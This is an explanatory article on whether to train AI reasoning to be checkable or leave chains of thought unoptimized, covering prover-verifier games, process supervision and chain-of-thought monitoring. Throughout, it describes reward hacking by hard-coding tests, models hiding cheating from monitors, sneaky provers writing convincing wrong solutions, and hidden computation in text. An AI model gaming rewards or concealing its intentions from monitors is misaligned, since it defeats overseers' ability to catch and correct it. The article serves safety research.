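# Training AI reasoning to be checkable versus leaving the chain of thought unoptimized

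## What is being trained: solutions, private reasoning and the reward

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working toward an answer. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so the steps a model writes out can influence later ones. Researchers reported in 2022 that prompting a model to reason step by step improved its results on hard problems. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make models write a long chain of thought before they answer or act. Early examples of these reasoning models are OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

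A person or another model can also read the same text to check the work or look for signs of misbehavior, such as tampering with tests. Some researchers want to train models so that a weaker checker can tell their correct solutions from their incorrect ones. Others want developers to put as little pressure as possible on the chain of thought, because they expect reasoning to be more revealing if it was never rewarded for looking good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organizations, that its usefulness for monitoring may be fragile. The two approaches are sometimes incompatible, and how far they conflict depends on which text a developer trains and what the reward takes into account.

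### How a reward reaches the reasoning

Given a prompt *x*, a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought *z*, then writes an output *o* in response to both *x* and *z*. The output is what the user or the surrounding software receives, such as a number, a paragraph, a change to a codebase or a command to another program. The same network, with the same weights, writes both texts, and little more than a marker separates them. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a template with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer, and rewarded the model for following it.

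For each question DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses, gave each response *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, and compared that reward with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes a response more probable if it does better than its group (a positive *A*ᵢ) and less probable if it does worse (a negative *A*ᵢ). The reward came from comparing the final answer with the known one in mathematics, and from running the code against a set of tests in programming. R1-Zero, the first model that the company trained this way, was not graded on the content of its reasoning. Its reasoning still grew to thousands of tokens, with more checking and more fresh starts, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

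Training can change *z* even though the reward ignores it. In Yan and Hewitt (2026), *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the reward depends only on the prompt and the output, but the update runs over every token of *z* and *o* and multiplies each token's contribution by the same *A*ᵢ. The first line of the reasoning therefore gets as much credit as the last line of the answer. If one response in a group passes the tests and the others fail, training raises the probability of everything in that response's chain of thought, including useful steps, idle steps and any remark about cutting corners.

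Korbak and colleagues compare *z* in this arrangement to a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce an output. Nobody grades activations, so training shapes them only through what they contribute to a rewarded result. They can therefore carry information that training penalizes in outputs. The same is true of *z*, which may, for instance, contain a plan to cheat.

### One coding task under three rewards

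Suppose a prompt asks for a function that adds up the digits of a number, and shows two tests: 12 should give 3, and 305 should give 8. The researchers hide a third test (999 should give 27) to check whether the function works for other numbers. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) used this design, with two visible tests and one hidden test, on a set of basic Python problems. A model can pass the visible tests by writing the real function, or by writing a program that returns 3 for 12 and 8 for 305 but fails on other numbers. The second program is an example of reward hacking, or obtaining the reward without doing the intended task.

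Let *T*(*o*) equal 1 if the program passes the two visible tests and 0 if it does not. The simplest reward is *r* = *T*(*o*). The real function and the fake one both get a reward of 1, so training may produce the fake one, especially where the real problem is hard. But *r* does not depend on *z*, so the model loses no reward by writing "I will just hard-code the two cases" there. If that sentence appears, a CoT monitor, usually another language model that reads *z* and flags suspicious passages, can flag it.

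Now the developer adds the monitor to the reward. Let *C*(*z*) equal 1 if the monitor flags nothing and 0 otherwise, and let *r* = *T*(*o*) × *C*(*z*). This puts direct optimization pressure on the reasoning, because the reward function takes *z* as an input. The model earns the full reward if it writes the real function, but also if it hard-codes the two cases and leaves any mention of that out of *z*. Which of these behaviors training produces is an empirical question. In a larger coding task, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that prolonged training against a monitor left much of the cheating in place and removed the signs of it from the reasoning.

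Another developer might keep *z* out of the reward and add a grader *G* that sees only the program and its accompanying note to the user. The grader lowers the score for any admission of a shortcut, and *r* = *T*(*o*) + *G*(*o*). Training the model to write reassuring notes could also make *z* more reassuring, because the same weights produce both, even though this reward doesn't score *z* any more than *T*(*o*) alone did. This is indirect optimization pressure, in which a training signal based on something other than the chain of thought changes the chain of thought anyway.

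Korbak and colleagues describe this route for outputs that developers optimize against a preference model, which predicts human ratings. They also describe less direct routes. If human raters see the chain of thought, it may sway the ratings used to train reward models, even though those models never read *z*. And if developers use a CoT monitor to find and repair flawed training tasks, the remaining flaws will tend to be those that a model exploits without writing about them. Baker and colleagues made such repairs while training a frontier model. They had no empirical evidence of the effect but thought it needed study.

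The reward *r* = *T*(*o*) already puts indirect pressure on *z*, because it makes *z* long and useful. The worry is about the narrower case in which a reward for how *o* looks changes what *z* reveals. The line between direct and indirect pressure is also a little blurred. Korbak and colleagues count rewards for shorter reasoning as direct supervision, whereas Baker and colleagues had listed length penalties among the "implicit" pressures. The first classification seems cleaner, because a length penalty has to measure *z*.

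Real training runs mix these approaches. In the full R1 model, which followed R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to limit interference with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on the reasoning and the summary together. Because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, it also added a reward equal to the share of words in *z* that belonged to the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. So a chain of thought that people describe as unoptimized may have had several rewards applied to it, and one has to check which rewards those were.

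### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers have used these three words loosely, sometimes interchangeably. Baker and colleagues define them in terms of a property *v* of the model's output that a monitor is trying to determine, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

- *z* is **faithful** with respect to *v* if it contains all the information relevant to predicting *v*. In statistical terms, it is a sufficient statistic for *v*.
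- *z* is **legible** to a given monitor if that monitor can follow it and get the information out.
- **Monitorability** is how well a monitor can in fact predict *v* from *z*.

This definition of faithfulness is narrower than the common one, which requires a trace to represent the whole process behind an answer. Baker and colleagues think no text could meet that broader standard. Their definition also does not require *z* to cause the output. If the network's activations had already determined the output and *z* only described this accurately, *z* would still be faithful with respect to *v*.

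Their example is a hiring decision. The prompt contains the résumés of Sally and Tim and asks whom to hire. Sally is by assumption the better candidate, but the model recommends Tim because he is a man. The property *v* is whether the decision is sexist. Suppose first that the trace *z* explains all of this in French, and that the monitor understands only English. The trace is faithful, but the monitor fails because the trace is illegible to it. A bilingual monitor would catch the problem.

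Suppose instead that *z* is a page of clear English about Tim's experience that doesn't mention anyone's sex. The monitor can follow every sentence, but the relevant fact is missing, so a more capable monitor would do no better with the same page. Baker and colleagues call a trace obfuscating when it actively supports the wrong conclusion about *v*, and a monitor that relies on such a trace will do worse than chance.

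These failures can be hard to tell apart from the outside. If a monitor predicts *v* accurately, then *z* is faithful with respect to *v* and legible to that monitor. If one monitor fails and another succeeds, the problem is legibility. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing from *z*, or it may be there in a form that none of them could read. This is one reason much recent work measures monitorability. No test establishes what happened inside the network the way a hidden test can establish whether a program cheats.

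Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, start from the same difficulty. They have a language model grade each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage, meaning whether *z* contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach *o*. A trace in the wrong language can get 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Coverage is a useful stand-in for faithfulness but, as they point out, not the same thing. The English page about Tim could plausibly score well on both scales, since a reader can follow it to the recommendation.

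Monitorability also has a mathematical form. Anwar and colleagues take the best possible monitor that sees *x* and *z*, take the best possible monitor that sees only *x*, and call the difference in their accuracy δ. They prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*v*; *z* | *x*))

where *I*(*v*; *z* | *x*), the conditional mutual information, measures how much *z* reduces uncertainty about *v* for someone who already knows the prompt. If *z* carries no such information, reading it cannot help. The converse fails for real monitors, which may misread *z*, or may understand it and still misjudge whether the resulting output counts as cheating.

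Some evidence suggests that there is a wide gap in practice between how readable reasoning is and how informative it is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps mattered to the answer, then tested how well the important steps could be identified from the text alone. This worked reasonably well for responses with wrong answers but hardly at all for those with right answers. A monitor that looks for an open statement of intent to cheat has an easier task than judging how much each step matters.

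### Two texts with one name

The phrase "chain of thought" causes much confusion. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could check. They called the results "chain-of-thought solutions" and labelled them *z*. But their *z* included the final answer and was the text the checker received, so it corresponds to *o* in the notation used above.

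Kirchner and colleagues therefore call a solution legible to a checker if the checker accepts correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones that look similar. They explicitly treat how the model arrived at the solution as a separate matter, explainability. This is reasonable for mathematics, because a proof's validity does not depend on how someone found it. The hiring recommendation is different, because the monitor is meant to find the unstated reason. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) notes that the literature defines legibility inconsistently, and cites this 2024 definition alongside the one that Emmons and colleagues apply to reasoning traces.

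Companies that sell access to proprietary reasoning models often supply only a summary of the reasoning, not *z* itself. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison for that reason. A clear summary doesn't prove that *z* is clear. But Baker and colleagues suggest that a separate model could write a presentable summary for users, so developers wouldn't need to train *z* to be presentable.

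When a model writes only a worked solution, with no reasoning before it, the solution is also the model's working, so training the solution to be clear trains the working too. Korbak and colleagues place less trust in such prompted chains of thought because they face the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Reasoning models write the reasoning and the solution as separate texts, so a developer can reward a checkable solution *o* while keeping the reasoning *z* out of the reward function. It is less clear whether the separation holds, because the same weights produce both texts.

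Training either text to be checkable carries risks, and so does leaving *z* alone. Rewarding clear solutions in *o* may help the people who rely on them, but the effect may also spread to *z* and remove what a monitor needs. Rewarding good reasoning in *z* may improve the reasoning or only its appearance. If *z* is left alone, ordinary training still need not preserve what a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a mismatch in purpose, since training shapes the reasoning to earn reward and a monitor later uses it for a different task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies in its *Issue Brief* (2026) to "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", all else equal. It also allows that process supervision, meaning feedback on the reasoning steps, may turn out to be the right choice even if it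 makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

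## The case for training reasoning and solutions to be checkable

Supporters of checkability training argue that anyone supervising a capable model will have to decide whether to rely on work that they may not have been able to produce themselves. Checking work is often easier than producing it, since a reader can follow a proof that she would never have found. But this only helps if the author laid out the work so that a mistake would be visible. Kirchner and colleagues compare this requirement to the written opinions that we ask of courts. They give the example of a very capable model writing a sorting program, which might be faster or shorter but almost impossible to review.

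An outcome-based reward does nothing to prevent this. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, with several attempts at the same question in a single solution, and late in training they became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The researchers showed solutions from different stages of training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower with the trained model's and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model itself often got wrong, which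 is where people most need to be able to check its solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues used a small language model to check solutions, instead of paying people to rate them for clarity and training on those ratings. A small model is cheaper to consult than a person, and researchers can vary its ability to see how much the gap between author and checker matters. Their approach assumes that if a weak model can check a solution, a hurried person can too.

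### A game between a strong model and a weak one

The training is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small model, the verifier. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier reads each problem and proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be right. In the main experiments, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover. The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

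Kirchner and colleagues want the game to end in a state with two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. They prove that an idealized version of the game has both properties at equilibrium. In this version, the verifier commits to a way of judging, and the prover, which can be any function, then responds as well as it can. If the verifier accepted any incorrect solution, the sneaky prover would write it, so a verifier that anticipates this has to choose a way of judging that accepts none. Real networks aren't guaranteed to reach that equilibrium, so in their experiments they aim for approximate versions of both properties.

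Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The researchers took a standard set of grade-school problems, added 100,000 synthetic ones, and split them in half so that the two models never trained on the same problem. Each round begins with the verifier, which sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher. A program labels these solutions by comparing each final answer with the known one. The verifier then stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the prover in both roles. For the next round, both models go back to their starting weights. Only the prover's solutions carry over, as additional training data for the verifier.

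The reward that worked best depends on how a solution compares with others for the same problem. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch that the prover wrote for that problem in that role. Let *c* be +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it is not, and let *h* be +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Then

*R* = *c* × *h* × *V*′ if *V*′ is above 0, and *R* = −1 otherwise.

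OpenAI's summary shows solutions to one problem from different rounds. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? The answer is 45. The table gives four solutions modelled on the published ones. Their verifier scores are invented for illustration and average 0.7.

| Solution | Verifier score | *V*′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
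|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, with every step explained | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| 45, in two terse lines | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |
| 36, because "5 × 9 = 36" | −0.8 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 75, because Shawna is "3 × 5 = 15" | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

Training pushes the prover toward the first solution in the helpful role and toward the last in the sneaky role. The terse solution in the second row is correct, yet in the helpful role it gets a lower reward than the wrong answer of 75, because it convinced the verifier less than the average solution did. This departs from the theory, which assumes that any correct solution gets a higher reward than any incorrect one in the helpful role. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately made this change to prioritize convincingness.

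Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which equals the verifier's score when the correctness of the answer matches the role and −2 otherwise. It worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly drifted into two recognizable styles, so the verifier could probably sort them by style without checking any mathematics. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis and add that they may not have tuned the second reward well. Under the first reward, a very small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly early on, but by the last round it did little better than chance.

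Each round is meant to stop the sneaky prover's earlier tricks from working. Once the verifier has trained on solutions that claim 5 × 9 = 36, that kind of error no longer gets a high score, and the sneaky prover has to find another. In OpenAI's example, the sneaky answer in round 1 contains this multiplication error. By round 3 the arithmetic is correct, but the answer translates a sentence into the wrong numbers, giving Shawna's age as 3 × 5 when it should be 3 × 3. The helpful prover scores highest when its correct solutions are easy to tell from these increasingly good fakes. Its clear, step-by-step style emerged because it scored well, not because Kirchner and colleagues prescribed a format.

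### What the game achieved, and what it cost

The helpful prover became more accurate over successive rounds, and its solutions stayed coherent. But it remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of performance known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. According to OpenAI, the game kept about half of the improvement that would have come from training for correctness alone.

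To test the solutions on people, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgments, after dropping four contractors who did no better than chance. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, with the same 45-second limit and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors' accuracy and speed improved over the rounds of training. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had already learned from human-written derivations. The game therefore seems to have raised the prover's accuracy while preserving a clarity that ordinary reinforcement learning destroys.

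Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that the effects of training against a small model carried over to people. They found signs of the same transfer for the sneaky solutions, which contractors misjudged more often in later rounds. This suggests that errors too subtle for a small model to catch are also harder for people to spot. But the evidence comes from an earlier pilot that they call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline in accuracy. The result supports the idea that a small verifier can stand in for a person, but it also means that the training produces, as a by-product, a model that is good at writing wrong solutions that people accept. The researchers suggest using that model to train critics, which are models that find flaws in other models' work.

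The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, using three different rewards, and found that the number of training steps an attack needed generally rose over the rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood every attack after the first round, within a limit of 8,000 steps, while those with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4. The researchers tested only one kind of adversary with a limited budget, and they don't claim that the verifiers would withstand others.

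The relative size of the two models also affected how well training worked. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, the method needs a verifier that is weaker than the prover but still able to check its work, and nobody knows how much weaker it should be when the prover is far beyond human ability.

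The human trial also tested a slightly different problem from the one that motivates it. The contractors judged school mathematics under a time limit, which stood in for a lack of expertise. Many of them could presumably have solved the problems themselves with more time. A biologist judging an unfamiliar argument about protein structure may instead not know which step to doubt. It is still unknown whether solutions that are legible to readers short on time are also legible to readers who lack expertise.

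### The need for known answers

The most important limitation Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge is that the game needs trustworthy labels, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier is not an obvious substitute. When they tried this and then retrained the verifier on the prover's output, the verifier became somewhat more robust, but the pilot found no significant improvement in human judgments.

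The case for checkability rests on work that people can't grade, but the training uses problems whose answers they already have. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on many kinds of labelled problem would stay legible on unlabelled ones, but they trained on a single dataset, so they could not test this. They also note that the method only suits tasks where words can justify an answer. A person can recognize a face, for example, without being able to explain how.

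Kirchner and colleagues published their paper, one of the main ones in favor of checkable solutions, in July 2024, shortly before OpenAI introduced o1. Their prover had no separate private reasoning, which they saw as a weakness. They thought their estimate of the tax might be too pessimistic, since one model could reason freely for accuracy and a second could turn the result into a legible proof. They preferred this arrangement because they thought any optimization pressure on the chain of thought might lower performance and encourage a model to hide its intentions.

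Kim and Lee tried the suggestion in February 2026 and found the tax again with much weaker models. They used Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the verifier. Training for correct answers raised accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0% on 1,024 held-out grade-school problems. A prover trained with a version of the 2024 game reached only 22.3%. Splitting the job between a solver and a second model that rewrites its solutions kept accuracy at 56.9%.

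The size of the tax therefore seems to depend heavily on the setup. Kim and Lee think that part of it comes from asking one model to be both correct and checkable, but that the lack of a chain of thought before the proof could be another main cause. That would matter a great deal for current reasoning models, which do write a chain of thought first. They also object that the 2024 paper's definition of completeness requires the prover to be right on every problem. A model can fail on some problems and still write correct, checkable solutions to others, so they define completeness as the verifier accepting every correct solution the model writes.

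Their results give less evidence on whether the training helps people or works on harder tasks. Kim and Lee stayed with grade-school mathematics and ran no human trial, though they observed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured. Roytburg and colleagues applied the idea to the reasoning traces of much stronger models but removed the adversary, so they tested whether a weaker model can use a stronger one's reasoning. This is useful to developers who want to train small models on a large model's traces. But a trace can be easy to use and still mislead, and a test without an adversary is less likely to detect this.

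### Feedback on every step

Process supervision trains the reasoning more directly by giving feedback on each step. The hope is that the model will reach right answers for the right reasons.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example of a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained only on final answers correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12. The answer is correct, so a grader that checks only the answer would give it full marks. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because the reasoning was so bad, but they also measured how common such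 cases were.

They did so with a 70-billion-parameter model on the same kind of grade-school problems. They counted how often the final answer was wrong and, among problems with right answers, how often human annotators found at least one faulty step. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. In the first two rows of the table, a majority vote among these solutions determined the answer. In the other rows, a reward model, a separate model trained to score solutions, helped to choose the answer.

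| Training | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Faulty step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
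| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | Reward model trained on final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two rows contain the main argument for process supervision. The two methods gave almost the same number of right answers, but the one that learned from human reasoning made fewer errors in its steps. Checking only the answers would have missed this difference. The exact error rates are uncertain. The 19.8%, for instance, would be 7.9% if both annotators had to agree that a step was wrong, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

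The last row complicates the argument, because training against a reward model that had learned only from final answers still removed most of the faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model's scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They argue that detecting a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer, so the reward model learned to detect bad steps. On problems like these, then, one can get much of the benefit of process supervision without step labels.

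Uesato and colleagues warn against expecting the same result outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards good reasoning to some extent. In other work, bad conduct can earn reward. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction may learn to steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, the assistant earns no extra reward for changing what users will want later. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. Process-based feedback requires judges who understand the work. A developer can train a system to design chips by measuring the chips' power consumption and area, but only an expert could grade each design decision.

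*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the stronger claim that process supervision is better even if one cares only about answers. The researchers worked with MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and with models built on GPT-4. Human labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions were published. To use the labelers' time well, the researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly.

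The resulting reward model gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If a solution has five steps at 0.98 each, its score is about 0.90. If one of them falls to 0.1, the score drops to about 0.09, so a single doubtful step gives an otherwise convincing solution a low score. Given many solutions to each problem, this reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. A reward model trained on final answers did less well, and the gap widened as the number of solutions to choose from grew. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which the models could not have seen in training, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained one and 61.3% for a majority vote.

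Those comparisons were not quite fair, because the two reward models had trained on different data. So Lightman and colleagues used the large reward model to label solutions for smaller ones, on identical datasets, and step labels worked better at every size. They attribute this to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so a reward model learns little from the fact that a solution failed and much more from where the first error is. They think the earlier tie in final answers happened because Uesato and colleagues had few labels.

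On these results, process supervision had what they call a negative alignment tax: the safer method also performed better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the company's announcement, presented this as a way to train a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". That goes beyond the experiment. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions against their reward model. They only used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, so their results show that step labels make a better grader, and leave open what a model's reasoning would look like after long training to please that grader. The finding by Baker and colleagues that such pressure can hide cheating is no contradiction, because a wrong step in algebra is visible on the page while an intention to cheat can simply go unwritten. (Bowen Baker was also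 one of Lightman's co-authors.)

Lightman and colleagues say that nobody knows how broadly their results generalize beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues note that the written steps need not represent what happens inside the network, and that this caution applies especially where a model might deceive. If they are right, process supervision can make the written reasoning valid without making it a true account of how the model reached its answer.

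Step labels are also expensive, particularly in fields where only experts can give them. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how researchers have largely replaced human labelers with an automated estimate. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step gets a good mark if many of those attempts reach the right answer. This is cheap, but it again requires known answers. It also weakens the original argument a little, since a confused step like Tyrion's would get a good mark as long as it tended to lead to 12.

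Models that grade reasoning steps may be unreliable on harder work. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites tests in which existing step-level reward models typically failed to generalize beyond the two standard sets of school and competition problems. On problems outside those sets, they did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that because a step-level reward model is learned, the model in training can learn to game it, just as it can game a learned judge of answers. It proposes checking steps with programs where possible. That suits formal work, but when a model acts in the world, it is often unclear until much later whether a single action was correct.

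### Reasoning in the assistant's own voice

A different argument for shaping the reasoning appeared in 2026, concerning motives more than mistakes. Many developers now use some form of character training to try to give a model a stable personality and values. The newsletter Interconnects describes a method in which developers write a personality's traits in the first person ("I am…"), have another model answer prompts in that character, and train the target model to prefer those answers. Such training usually concerns the output, which leaves open what should happen to the reasoning that comes before it.

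Models seem to differ in whose thinking the chain of thought presents. In Anthropic's Claude models, it tends to read as if the assistant itself were thinking, while in OpenAI's models it often reads as if a detached planner were working out what the assistant should say. If a user asks for a letter telling investors that a product passed its safety tests when it failed one, one model might write "I don't want people to invest because of something false", and another might write "the assistant should refuse to make misleading claims". If both then decline in the same words, a reward based on the output would be the same for both.

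But the reward also reinforces whatever reasoning came before the output. According to the argument, training in the first case directly strengthens the honest motive, while in the second it strengthens an ability to predict what a good assistant would do. A model with quite different motives could also use that ability, so the first kind of training might produce a character that holds up better in unfamiliar situations. If this is right, developers who rely on character training have a reason to make the reasoning sound like the assistant, either by rewarding reasoning in that voice or by first training the model on many examples of it.

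One objection is that OpenAI's models have a fairly stable character even though a detached planner seems to do their thinking. Defenders of the argument answer that Claude's character appears even more robust, but concede that Anthropic may simply be better at character training. Developers could instead train the character on outputs without any reasoning and hope that it spreads to the chain of thought. OpenAI's models show little sign of such spreading, and if it worked fully, it would still reshape the chain of thought, with much the same risk to monitoring.

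This is the most speculative part of the case. Its proponent offers no experiment, calls the story "handwavy", and explicitly does not recommend the practice. The claim is that a company will be tempted to optimize the chain of thought if a consistent voice makes for a more robust character and the company values that robustness above monitorability. The argument also assumes that a sentence about not wanting to mislead investors reflects a motive that helped to produce the refusal. If the sentence is only a manner of writing, rewarding it may just teach the model to write that way.

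## The case for leaving the chain of thought unoptimized

Korbak and colleagues argue that developers can learn more from a model's reasoning if training hasn't rewarded it for how it sounds. They signed their July 2025 position paper as individuals, so it doesn't commit their employers. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among the four researchers who endorsed it.

An outcome-based reward doesn't depend on the content of the chain of thought, so a plan to cheat can remain there. A model might instead do all its planning in its activations, but Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect written plans. On hard tasks a model has to write down some of its reasoning (necessity), and on easier ones it tends to do so anyway (propensity).

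### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

Nearly all frontier language models are Transformers, which produce each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below it for the current and earlier tokens. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward through the text, but never back down. To get a result from the top to the bottom, the model has to write a token, which becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass.

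The chain of thought serves as a model's working memory. Suppose a model has to follow 500 instructions, each of which changes a number in a way that depends on the previous result, and that each of its 60 layers can carry out one instruction. It can then follow at most 60 instructions in one pass. A wider network could do more work in parallel, but that doesn't help when each step has to wait for the last. If the model writes down the number it has reached, it can start again from there, and eight such notes are enough to finish the task.

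Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put this argument into mathematical form in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers each, and count the longest sequence in which every operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such sequence between one readable point, such as a token, and the next.

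For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, they calculate that this depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, whereas every token the model writes starts the count again. The steps are elementary arithmetic, so the figure doesn't say how much of a plan fits into one pass. But under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time are out of reach for shallow computations, however much they do in parallel, and one of these problems is a standard form of planning.

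The architecture forces a model to put information into the text, but not to make that information understandable. People can usually understand it because models learned from human writing and tend to use words as people do. In principle, though, a model could use ordinary words as a private code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that Transformers could in theory hide computation in text undetectably, and they expect that fine-tuning a model to do so would eventually work.

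A readable chain of thought may also leave out the part a monitor needs to see. An agent that moves a company's database to a new server may have to write out the stages of the move, but it might decide to keep a copy of the passwords in a single forward pass, without writing the decision down. Korbak and colleagues accept that this can happen even on hard tasks. So when a task requires written reasoning, some of the reasoning will appear in the text, but a monitor may not find the incriminating part there.

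### Thinking aloud out of habit

The evidence for propensity comes from observing models. Korbak and colleagues cite reasoning that contained "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and an agent that explained a payment with the words "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Such sentences seem unnecessary for the task. In a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when a prompt tells them to. Researchers also read the reasoning to find faults in their own tests, such as when a model remembers the answer or suspects it is being tested.

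Finding a plan to sabotage a program in the chain of thought gives the developer important evidence, but finding no such plan reveals very little if the model could have carried out the sabotage without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues warn that clean reasoning on such tasks could create a false sense of security.

They also say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from habit. This matters because a habit is probably easier to lose. A model might learn to skip the revealing steps if it is penalized for long reasoning or is aware that someone is reading. Necessity should last as long as the tasks are hard enough and the architecture stays the same.

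### Four ways to lose it

Korbak and colleagues name drift as one of four threats to monitorability. Before reasoning models, nearly all the pressure in training came from text that people had written or rated. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't rely on such text, so enough of this training might lead a model to develop a useful shorthand that nobody else can follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but that this may change if developers scale up reasoning training.

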